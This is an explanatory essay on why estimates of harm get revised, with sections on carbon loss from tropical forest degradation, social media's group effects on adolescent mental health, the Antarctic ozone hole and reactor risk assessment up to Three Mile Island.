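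One argument against including forgone absorption is that it risks double counting. Forgone absorption is carbon that stays in the air, not carbon that anyone emits. Scientists who compile a global carbon budget estimate how much the world's surviving forests absorb each year, so the loss of a forest already lowers that total. Also adding the forgone carbon to emissions would count it twice. The 2.12 petagram figure is useful for comparing a lost forest with a surviving one, but it should not go into a national emissions inventory.

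The baseline may also be too optimistic. Yadvinder Malhi, another co-author, told Mongabay that the team assumed the forests would still be absorbing carbon in 2050. Later that year the Brazilian climate scientist Carlos Nobre said that recent studies had found the Amazon absorbing less than before, possibly because record droughts had killed many trees. He added that its southeast might already release more carbon than it absorbs. If absorption fell steadily from its 2013 level to zero in 2050, the 0.9 petagrams in the rough calculation would halve. But some research has found that tropical forests grow faster as atmospheric carbon dioxide rises, which would push the figure higher.

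Some of the lost forest might not have survived until 2050. According to an analysis reported by the trade publication Wood Central, the world's intact forest shrank by 7.1 million hectares a year through 2013 and by 9.4 million a year since 2014. Allowing for later losses in the baseline would reduce the carbon cost of earlier ones. But including forgone absorption is reasonable, since leaving it out amounts to assuming that the forest had stopped growing. An estimate should show it on a separate line, with its end date and assumed rate of absorption, so that readers can see how much of the total depends on these assumptions.

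### What later measurements found

The evidence for edge effects has become much stronger since 2019. Bourgoin and colleagues used a laser instrument on the International Space Station to measure canopy height. Canopy height and biomass were 20% to 30% lower near clearings and roads than in undisturbed forest at least 3 kilometres from any edge. In places the team detected the effect 1.5 kilometres into the forest, whereas earlier researchers had measured it to a depth of 120 metres. With the deeper zone, edge effects cover about 206 million hectares, or 18% of the remaining tropical moist forest, which is more than three times the area that the 120-metre depth gives. The new figure revises the estimate for a pathway that was already known.

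The same researchers found no recovery at forest edges up to 30 years old. They compared edges of different ages instead of following the same trees over time, which is reliable only if the places were otherwise alike. Pullano, in *Deforestation's unexpected side effect on climate change*, reports a separate study's estimate that edges in the Amazon lost 947 million tonnes of carbon between 2001 and 2015, equal to a third of the loss from deforestation.

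*A meta-analysis of carbon losses and gains from tropical moist forest degradation* (Heinrich, Holcomb and colleagues, 2026) combined 146 studies of changes in above-ground carbon after forest damage. In the first few years, burned forests lost an average of 49% of this carbon, selectively logged forests 34%, and forests exposed to edge effects 31%. Losses varied widely between forests, with standard deviations of 19 to 26 percentage points. The results support Maxwell and colleagues' decision to count logging and edge effects.

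They also show that damaged forests can recover. After 20 years, recovering degraded forests held between 41% and 117% as much above-ground carbon as undisturbed forest, while forests regrowing on completely cleared land held between 1% and 74%. Bourgoin and colleagues found much slower recovery, with logged forests regaining about 11% of their biomass in 20 years, compared with 25% to 32% in earlier studies. If the faster rates are right, assuming that damaged forest stops absorbing carbon would overstate the harm.

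Fuller accounting can also find gains that cancel out the newly discovered losses. *Carbon losses from deforestation and widespread degradation offset by extensive growth* reported losses in the woodlands of southern Africa well above the best previous estimates, but it also found widespread, previously uncounted growth, mostly in remote areas, that offset them.

The evidence on animals is weaker. Elephants, hornbills and other large fruit-eaters spread the seeds of many trees, so hunting them can change which trees replace the old ones. Osuri, Ratnam and colleagues (2016), in *Contrasting effects of defaunation on aboveground carbon storage across the global tropics*, simulated this at ten sites by replacing trees whose large seeds depend on animals with trees drawn at random from the rest of the site. When all such trees were replaced, forests in Africa, the Americas and South Asia lost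 2% to 12% of their above-ground carbon. In Southeast Asia and Australia, carbon changed by no more than about 1% in either direction, because many of the trees there spread their seeds without animals and grow very large.

*Defaunation of large-bodied frugivores reduces carbon storage in a tropical forest* (Chanthorn, Hartig and colleagues, 2019) reported a similar simulation for a plot in Thailand, where those very large trees are less common, and found a loss of 2.4% to 3.0%. The difference therefore depends on the mix of trees and not just on the continent. Neither team watched a forest change after its animals had gone. Osuri and colleagues also said that nobody knows how long the change takes, though it is probably much slower than the losses from logging. This makes it hard to say how much of the loss belongs in a total that stops at 2050.

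### When one loss causes the next

Estimates that omit logging damage and edge effects can be corrected by adding the further carbon lost for each hectare cleared. A feedback is harder to include because each loss makes the next more likely. When people clear land beside a forest, sun and wind dry out the edge and large trees die. The dead wood feeds fires, which can spread up to a kilometre into the forest, according to Bourgoin and colleagues. The fires kill more trees, which lets in more sun and dries the forest further. Selective logging can start the same loop by opening the canopy and leaving dry debris on the ground.

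Losing intact forest also leads people to clear more, because roads and clearings make the remaining forest easier to reach. *Land in limbo* found that by 2020 people had cleared about half of the Indonesian forest that was already degraded in 1990, compared with 17% of the forest that was intact in 1990. Location must explain some of that gap, since land that loggers can reach easily is also convenient for farmers.

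Researchers have measured the lower canopy at forest edges and the fires near them, but not how much each round of damage adds to the next. Fire accounted for 21.2% of the reduction in the world's intact forest area between 2000 and 2013 and for 39.9% between 2020 and 2025, according to Wood Central. A drying feedback would produce this increase, but so could hotter weather. If the surviving forest is drying out, future emissions will be higher than a fixed sum predicts, but forgone removals will be smaller because the lost forest would have absorbed less carbon.

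### Deaths from local heat

These estimates cover only carbon, so they leave out the other harms of clearing. Forests shade the ground and cool the air by releasing water, so people living nearby get hotter when the trees go. Carly Reddington and colleagues estimated in *Tropical deforestation is associated with considerable heat-related mortality* (2025) that local warming from tropical deforestation is associated with about 28,000 deaths a year. They modelled this figure from data on temperature, population and death rates rather than counting individual deaths. Planting trees elsewhere could make up for the lost carbon, but it would not prevent these deaths.

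## Has the harm of social media been underestimated, or is it still unknown?

The researchers who raised the estimated tolls of lead and forest loss identified what earlier figures had left out and estimated its size. Critics of the early figures on social media have also identified an omission, the effect of one person's use on other people, but they have no agreed estimate of its size. Most of the argument is about the mental health of teenagers and young adults. In the United States, the number of 18- to 23-year-olds who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022). Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, thinks social media was a substantial cause of such increases. Other researchers think its effect is small or still unknown.

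### Small correlations

In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Digital technology use explained 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, about as much as eating potatoes did, according to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*. A share of variation is the square of a correlation, so 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. A teenager whose use is one standard deviation above another's has an expected well-being about 0.06 standard deviations lower, equivalent to about one point on an IQ test.

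The size of the association depends partly on which outcome is measured. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, discusses Jeff Hancock and colleagues' analysis of 226 studies, which found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and a broad measure of well-being, but correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. Even a correlation of 0.18 explains only about 3% of the variation, but a correlation that small can accompany a large difference between the heaviest and lightest users. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one.

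These correlations do not establish a cause. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in a review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* that young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or use them differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support her claim. They point to studies that followed the same children over time and found that heavier use came before worse symptoms, including one of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15. They accept that some studies find that social media use and symptoms each influence the other.

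### Trials in which individuals quit

Experiments can rule out reverse causation by asking or paying randomly chosen users to cut down and comparing them with users who carry on as before. The psychologist Chris Ferguson averaged 27 social media experiments and found an improvement of 0.088 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.197. Because the interval includes zero, he concluded that the experiments undermined the claim that cutting down would help.

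Other researchers reanalysed his data and found that people who stopped for less than a week felt worse (−0.175), perhaps because of something like withdrawal, while people who stopped for longer felt better (0.156). A separate analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants reported improvements of 0.19 for depression, 0.22 for well-being and 0.28 for anxiety. An effect of 0.2 would move an average person from the 50th to about the 58th percentile.

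The pooled estimate therefore roughly doubled or tripled because researchers changed which trials and outcomes they averaged, not because they added a pathway. The higher figures may be too high. In one of the largest experiments, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that leaving Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 US election improved people's emotional state by only 0.060 standard deviations. Participants also know whether they have quit, and Braghieri and colleagues point out that those paid to stop may report feeling better because they think the researchers expect it.

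Even a modest average effect can matter across a population, just as the loss of 5 IQ points from lead did. Haidt and Rausch use a well-being scale with an average of about 51 and a standard deviation of about 7, where a score below 41 suggests depression. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, the share below 41 would fall from about 7.7% to 5.0%, or by a third. This calculation assumes that everyone would gain equally and that a few weeks' improvement among trial participants would carry over to a whole population.

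### What changes when everybody is online

All of these trials share a limitation. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, compares them to persuading one tenant to quit smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers. The tenant stops smoking but still breathes second-hand smoke. He uses the comparison only to explain the trials' design, not to suggest that social media is as harmful as smoking.

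Felton describes several kinds of spillover that could reach a teenager who has quit social media. Her friends may show her posts on their own phones. If social media makes them anxious or depressed, their mood may affect hers. They may do most of their socialising online, which leaves her out and gives her fewer chances to meet them in person. Institutions also adapt. News outlets, for example, may publish more negative stories because those spread better, and she will read them whether or not she has an account. Adaptation can help her too, if public pressure makes companies remove harmful content.

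Let Y(own use, others' use) be a teenager's level of distress, where 1 means using social media and 0 means not using it. A trial of individuals measures Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), because everyone else uses social media in both cases. The effect of a whole peer group using social media is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0).

Suppose every pupil in a school uses social media. If none of them did, each would score 10 on a scale of distress. A pupil's own use adds 2 points. Her schoolmates' use adds another 3, whether or not she uses it herself, because they spend less time together in person. If she is the only one who doesn't use it, she feels excluded, which adds 1. A second school is the same, except that schoolmates' use lowers her distress by 3, perhaps because pupils use it to arrange more outings and to look after one another.

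| Situation | Distress if others' use harms | Distress if others' use helps |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody uses social media | 15 | 9 |
| One pupil quits alone (her score) | 14 | 8 |
| Everybody quits | 10 | 10 |

If one pupil quits social media in a trial, her distress falls by 1 point in both versions, so the result can't show which version is true. If the whole school quits, distress falls by 5 points in the first version and rises by 1 in the second. If exclusion added 3 points instead of 1, quitting alone in the first version would raise a pupil's distress from 15 to 16, although quitting together would still lower it by 5.

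Surveys have the same problem, because non-users are exposed to their schoolmates' use, just as Kehoe's comparison groups were exposed to lead. If most schools were like the first one, the 3 points would hardly show up in a figure such as Orben and Przybylski's 0.4%.

Trials also measure the effect of quitting, usually for a few weeks and often among adults, whereas the dispute is about children who join and stay for years. Quitting might undo only part of the damage, because a habit of comparing oneself with others may persist. The benefits of quitting could also fade as people get used to it. Researchers have already used the individual design to study chatbots, as in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), although Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) had urged them in *From social media to artificial intelligence* to correct the weaknesses of research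 on digital harms before studying AI.

### Attempts to measure the group effect

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked US college students how much money they would need to give up an app for a month. Students asked for an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the researchers asked about quitting along with most other students on campus, students were on average willing to pay for it to happen. This is a collective trap, in which each person stays because the others are there, although many would prefer that nobody was. In the same study, 58% of the students said they would rather live in a world without Instagram.

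The result is good evidence that other people's use leaves anyone who stays away worse off. But prices measure what students want, not how depressed they are, and someone might pay to be rid of an app that only wastes time.

Braghieri and colleagues measured mental health directly. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. The researchers matched the opening dates at 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national survey of students' health, and compared changes at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Because most students at a college joined quickly, the estimates include the effect of their friends' use as well as their own.

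Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. This is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. The effect seemed to grow with exposure over the first two and a half years. It was especially strong among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus. Braghieri and colleagues calculate, under what they call relatively strong assumptions, that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades.

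Dean Eckles, who previously worked for Facebook and Twitter, examined the comparison in a blog post, *thefacebook and mental health trends*. Facebook opened first at elite universities and last at a group that included many community colleges. Students at the elite universities already had worse mental health before it arrived, by about as much as the estimated effect. Braghieri and colleagues assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, which is hard to believe of such different institutions. Without the elite universities, the estimate falls to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, which is within two standard errors of zero. Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving them out could bias the estimate downwards, because their students may be more vulnerable and had used Facebook for longest. Eckles answered that if those students were already more vulnerable, there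 was more reason to doubt the parallel trends. He still considers this kind of study promising because it accounts for spillovers.

If the group effect were several times the individual effect, the college study should have found a much larger figure than the trials did. It found 0.085, which is only slightly above the 0.060 that Allcott and colleagues found when individuals left the same platform, and below the pooled trial results. The comparison is rough, because Facebook in 2004 had no news feed and its users were college students, whereas the trial took place in 2020. Still, the best-known study of a whole community joining social media does not show a large hidden harm.

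Studies of broadband cover larger groups. High-speed internet reached some regions years before others, and Haidt and Rausch cite research from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after it arrived, mostly among young people and especially among girls and women. Researchers in England also found lower well-being among adolescents. These studies capture spillovers within a region, but they cannot isolate the effect of social media, because a fast connection also brings games, films, news and new kinds of work.

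Haidt and Rausch found one study with the opposite result. In the United States between 2000 and 2008, well-being improved and suicides fell where broadband spread. The study attributed this to lower unemployment and poverty, and most of those years came before Facebook opened to the public. Such an economic benefit would offset part of any harm to mental health.

The most direct test would assign whole groups at random. Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani ran one such trial, which Felton describes as suggestive evidence that each person benefits more when others quit too. It appears to be the Indonesian experiment that Yaputra (2026) reports in *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health*, with 1,502 social media users from 30 provincial capitals. But only about a third of the other people in each group deactivated their accounts, so the trial did not show what happens when nearly everybody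 leaves.

### How large could the missing harm be?

Haidt and Rausch argue that group effects could be much larger than the individual effects measured in short trials. When teenagers moved their social lives online in the early 2010s, they spent less time together in person, so even those without accounts lost some of their friends' company. A teenager who quits alone for two weeks does not regain that company. Age may matter too, since one study found the strongest links between use and poor mental health at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys, while many trials recruited college students.

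The timing of the decline in teenagers' life satisfaction is also consistent with harm from social media. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories, and rose significantly only in South Korea. Haidt and Rausch say they are making the case for the prosecution, and accept that their evidence does not prove that social media was a major cause of the trend. They also give no estimate of the group effect.

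The evidence is stronger for harms that average well-being scores were not designed to count. In 2022, Snapchat received about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish someone's intimate pictures. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Estimates scaled up from such figures are less reliable. Haidt and Rausch apply the 13% to 39 million American social media users aged 10 to 19 and report 5.7 million victims in any week, but 13% of 39 million is 5.1 million. Their calculation also applies a rate for young Instagram users to older teenagers and other platforms.

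Sceptics accept that the trials have a blind spot. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, another chapter of the World Happiness Report, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) note that people who take a break from social media remain among others who use it. But they treat this as one more reason for uncertainty, alongside unreliable reports of screen time, growing awareness of mental illness, and economic pressures that changed over the same years. They also compared reports on social media and young people from three US bodies and found that less than 1% of the sources overlapped. The National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, while the Surgeon General's office concluded that the evidence was insufficient to call the platforms safe. Both conclusions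 can be true, since they differ mainly over whether harm or safety has to be proved.

The two camps also dispute individual studies. The 2026 commentary *Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used* argues that the studies can't be used to judge social media's effect on adolescents because they hide harm by combining different groups and technologies. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) had earlier replied to what appears to be the same critique, saying that it lacked elements of genuine scientific inquiry.

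The pattern across countries is harder for Haidt and Rausch to explain. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) report in *International evidence on happiness and social media* that people under 25 were happier in 2023–2025 than in 2006–2010 in 85 of 136 countries. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, however, their rating of their own lives fell by an average of 0.86 points on a 0-to-10 scale. These results are compatible with the fall in 15-year-olds' life satisfaction between 2015 and 2018, which covers a shorter period, younger people and fewer countries. Rising incomes could also have hidden a harm in some places. But social media spread far beyond the English-speaking world, so it cannot explain why young people in these four countries fared worse unless they use it differently or something else makes them more vulnerable to it. An effect that researchers measured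 among young Americans may not apply elsewhere, just as the American risk curve for lead may not. CSMaP's *testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes an experiment in 23 countries that should help with this question, but its participants cut down on social media individually, so it won't measure group effects.

The group effect therefore resembles what the US toxic substances agency calls a "potential" pathway, one that assessors can neither confirm nor rule out. Bursztyn's prices make some spillover very likely, so entering it as zero would be a mistake. But the evidence does not support multiplying the trial results by a large number.

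### Australia's ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from holding accounts. In principle this is the experiment that researchers lacked, because a whole age group is supposed to leave at once. So far most of it has stayed. In the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), Australia's online safety regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and three months later:

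| Measure | Before the ban | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

Half of the children who kept an account said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being, as expected after so small a change in use. If the 4.4% who stopped had each improved by 0.2 standard deviations, the average would have moved by less than 0.01, while the smallest change the regulator reported as statistically significant was 0.09.

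Other surveys also found that the ban has changed little. In a study of 408 adolescents that BMJ Group announced in June 2026, more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. Compared with the older group, the ban would appear to have cut younger teenagers' daily use by 18 percentage points instead of 9. But the sample was small, and younger friends' use may also affect how much the older group uses the platforms. A later study of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 found that 105 had kept or created an account, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026).

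Some children have also moved to other services. *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, by Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, which advises the regulator, reports that the share using messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Messaging could make leaving the apps easier if it replaces some of what they provided, but it could also carry some of the same harms.

Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* describes a TED talk in which Odgers argued against bans of this kind. The Australian figures can't yet support either side, because they reflect enforcement more than what happens when children leave social media. The drop in the share who think that "most kids" use social media is more interesting, since a collective trap should loosen as people stop believing that everyone else is in it. The regulator plans further surveys up to two years after the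 ban began. If platforms enforce the law, the most informative evidence will come from children who reach their teens without ever having had an account.

### The Bradford trial

A trial in the English city of Bradford has a better chance of measuring the group effect. Its registration, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), sets a target of 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 in 10 to 12 secondary schools. The researchers will randomly assign 30 to 36 whole year groups to one of two versions of an app. One limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it between 9 pm and 7 am, and the other only records use. The restrictions will last six weeks, and the main outcome is anxiety. The trial is due to finish in May 2027.

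In the individual trials, anxiety improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. A much larger improvement in Bradford would be strong evidence that cutting down together does more than cutting down alone. A similar or smaller one would suggest that group effects are modest over six weeks, provided that most pupils keep to the limits.

The comparison will be imperfect because no pupils in the trial cut down alone while their classmates carry on. Felton suggests a two-stage design that would include such pupils, in which researchers first assign groups to different programmes and then individuals within each group. Every school in Bradford will also contain both restricted and unrestricted year groups. If restricted pupils spend more time with friends in other years, those friends may benefit too, which would shrink the measured difference. Many of the pupils will already have used social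 media for years, so even a clear result would not show how they would have fared if their whole generation had never joined.

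## Why did careful models of ozone loss and reactor accidents miss what happened?

Researchers have no detailed model of how social media might harm whole peer groups, but in the 1970s scientists had detailed models of the harms from two other technologies. Chemists calculated, reaction by reaction, how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer. Engineers calculated, component by component, how often a nuclear reactor's core would melt. In 1979 a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and in 1985 British scientists reported that a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. The chemists' models did not include the process that caused the Antarctic loss, but the engineers had described most of the steps in the Three Mile Island accident several years before it happened.

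### Forecasts of ozone loss

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that CFCs, which react with almost nothing near the ground, would drift up until ultraviolet light broke them apart and released chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps:

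Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and starts the cycle again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. It stops only when it becomes part of a more stable gas, called a reservoir, mainly hydrogen chloride (HCl) or chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). The second step also needs free oxygen atoms, which are common only at about 40 kilometres, so the models predicted most of the loss there, well above the bulk of the ozone.

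How much ozone the world would lose depended on how much chlorine sat in the reservoirs, and so on dozens of reaction rates that chemists were still measuring. The US National Academy of Sciences forecast the eventual loss, after many decades of steady CFC emissions, four times in eight years:

| Forecast | Eventual loss of ozone from CFCs |
|---|---|
| Rowland and Molina's early prediction | 7–13% |
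| Academy, 1976 | 7.5% |
| Academy, 1979 | 16.5% |
| Academy, 1982 | 5–9% |
| Academy, 1984 | 2–4% |

Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that the 1979 panel expected half of the 16.5% loss within 30 years, and that a British government report described such estimates as being of doubtful significance. One reason the forecast had risen was a new measurement showing that nitric oxide reacts faster than previously thought with a hydrogen compound in the stratosphere, which produces more of the molecules that free chlorine from hydrogen chloride. New rates for other reactions then brought the forecast down again. *The Hole Story* (1992), an article in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine sceptical of environmental alarms, reports that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might even increase. This is compatible with the last row of the table, which covers CFCs alone,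 because rising methane and carbon dioxide added ozone in the models.

The revisions changed the expected harm to health. The Academy estimated in 1982 that each 1% of ozone lost would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). If harm rises in proportion, the 1979 forecast implies roughly 200,000 to 500,000 extra cases, and a 3% loss implies 36,000 to 90,000. But the revisions only corrected estimates for one known pathway. By 1984 the forecasts were falling and the problem looked less urgent than it had in 1979.

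### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published ozone measurements from Halley Bay, a station on the Antarctic coast. The October average there had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. (Three hundred units would form a layer of pure ozone 3 millimetres thick at ground level.) The models had predicted a worldwide loss of about 1% or less by then. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values, but its software flagged readings below 180 units as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared.

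The explanation, which Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed in 1986, involves clouds:

1. In the dark Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds isolates the air over the pole. It cools below about −78 °C, and thin clouds form even though the stratosphere is very dry.
2. The two reservoir gases react on the surface of the cloud particles: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃. As gases they hardly react with each other at all. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, which removes the nitrogen compounds that would otherwise lock the chlorine up again.
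3. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine molecules (Cl₂) into atoms.
4. The atoms destroy ozone through a second cycle, in which two ClO molecules join and sunlight then breaks the pair apart. This cycle needs no free oxygen atoms, so it works between about 12 and 20 kilometres, where most of the polar ozone is.

Some scientists thought instead that ozone-poor air had risen from below, and others that an active sun had produced nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone. The three theories predicted different measurements, so data from expeditions in 1986 and 1987 could distinguish them. Nitrogen oxides were scarce, which ruled out the solar theory. Nitrous oxide, which is plentiful lower down, was also scarce, so the air had been sinking, not rising. In September 1987 NASA flew a converted spy plane from southern Chile into the isolated air. ClO rose more than a hundredfold as the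 plane crossed the boundary, and by the middle of the month ozone fell almost exactly where ClO rose. Meanwhile, laboratory teams, including Molina's, showed that the reservoir gases react quickly on ice.

Chemists had noticed in the 1970s that chlorine nitrate reacts on the walls of laboratory vessels, but they treated this mainly as a nuisance that spoiled measurements of reactions between gases. A satellite team described the polar clouds in 1982. Both findings were in print before 1985, but nobody had published a model in which such reactions took place on the clouds over Antarctica. According to the chapter on predictions in a 1985 international assessment, available on the website of NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, modellers had spent more than a dozen years extending their work to cover exhaust from high-flying aircraft, CFCs, other halogen compounds and fertiliser. The reactions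 they included were still almost entirely between gases.

Few people live under the hole, and it closes each year around November, so it does not show that the total harm was many times larger than forecast. But chlorine also thinned ozone elsewhere more than the gas-phase models had predicted. By the early 1990s the global average was about 5% below its pre-1980 level, partly because particles from a volcanic eruption provided more surfaces for the same kind of chemistry. The 1984 forecast had predicted a smaller loss, many decades later. Governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, before the results of that month's flights were out, so we cannot observe what continued emissions would have done.

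### How engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown

Chemists could measure the ozone layer, but in the early 1970s no commercial reactor had ever melted down. Engineers therefore had to estimate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. Analysts now also apply this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, to AI.

An event tree starts with one mishap and follows what could happen next. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operating a reactor, and the emergency pumps then fail 1 time in 100. Multiplying along the branch gives one melted core in 100,000 reactor-years. Analysts do the same for every other branch and add up the results. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. If either of two faults would disable a system, their probabilities add (roughly, when both are small). If it takes both faults, their probabilities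 multiply, provided the faults are independent.

Assuming that failures are independent can make an accident seem much less likely than it is. If two pumps each fail 1 time in 100, and their failures are independent, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures are common-cause failures, in which a single event such as a fire in shared cables disables both pumps, both will fail about 1 time in 1,000.

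The first full use of the method was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its 1957 predecessor had estimated only how bad an accident could be, because nobody thought the probability could be calculated. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, a government safety expert who was won over by Rasmussen's plan but still worried: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen's team analysed two reactors in detail, extended the results to 100, and estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way. The summary compared the chance that 100 reactors would kill many people with the chance that a meteorite would.

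### What the Lewis review found

Heavy criticism led the commission to ask seven specialists, under the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much.

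Their clearest example concerned control rods, which engineers insert to stop the nuclear reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. Tests had shown that a single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a trillion. If one rod's failure makes the other two fail in 1% of cases, all three fail together 1 time in a million. The team had no evidence about where the true figure lay between these two, so it took the geometric mean, the square root of their product, and got 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They thought a later analysis by the commission's staff was far better. It used a real case, in which a shutdown system had failed during a test in Germany,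 and put the probability of the whole system failing at four to five times the original study's figure.

The reviewers also looked at the predicted harm from radiation after an accident. Rasmussen's team had assumed that a given dose adds a fixed number of cancers, whatever a person's existing risk. If the dose instead multiplied that risk for life, the predicted number of cancers would rise about fourfold.

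Lewis and colleagues accepted that nobody can list every possible accident. They argued that the useful question is whether analysts can show that the omitted ones add little risk. In the three years since the study's publication, nobody had found a new sequence of failures that doubled or tripled the estimated risk, but some of the reviewers had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than experience alone had established. The reviewers also disputed the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people were negligible.

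In March 1975, a worker's candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that burned cables running close together. It disabled all five emergency cooling systems of one reactor, according to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Rasmussen's team added an appendix estimating a 1 in 300 chance that the fire would have melted the core. Part of that calculation treated four relief valves as if they had failed at random after five and a half hours, when in fact they had run out of compressed air. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same logic, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

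On the power industry's side, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* also concluded that the study's error bars were too small, by a factor of 13, and that the study had probably overstated the average risk by a factor of 12. Critics and defenders disagreed about whether the study overstated or understated the risk, but agreed that its stated uncertainty was much too small. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by withdrawing its endorsement of the study's summary.

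### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, about six months after the Lewis review, a relief valve at the second Three Mile Island reactor opened to release pressure and then stuck open, draining water from the cooling system. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators believed that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a reading on another instrument made the system appear too full, so the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The water fell below the top of the core, which overheated. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have survived, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had let the pumps run.

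The Reactor Safety Study had covered much of this. It found that small leaks were far more likely than a large pipe rupture and could do the same damage, and it listed small leaks and human error among the main contributors to risk. Regulators kept concentrating on large ruptures anyway, as Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978. There was another warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote in an internal memo that the core would quite possibly have been uncovered if Davis-Besse had been running at full power. Nobody told the other plants how their operators should respond.

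The Reactor Safety Study did not account well for people making an accident worse. It could estimate the probability that an operator would forget to open a valve, but it had no comparable way to estimate how often a whole crew would misread the plant and turn down a working safety system, as happened at Three Mile Island. The two reactors it analysed also came from different manufacturers than the Three Mile Island reactor.

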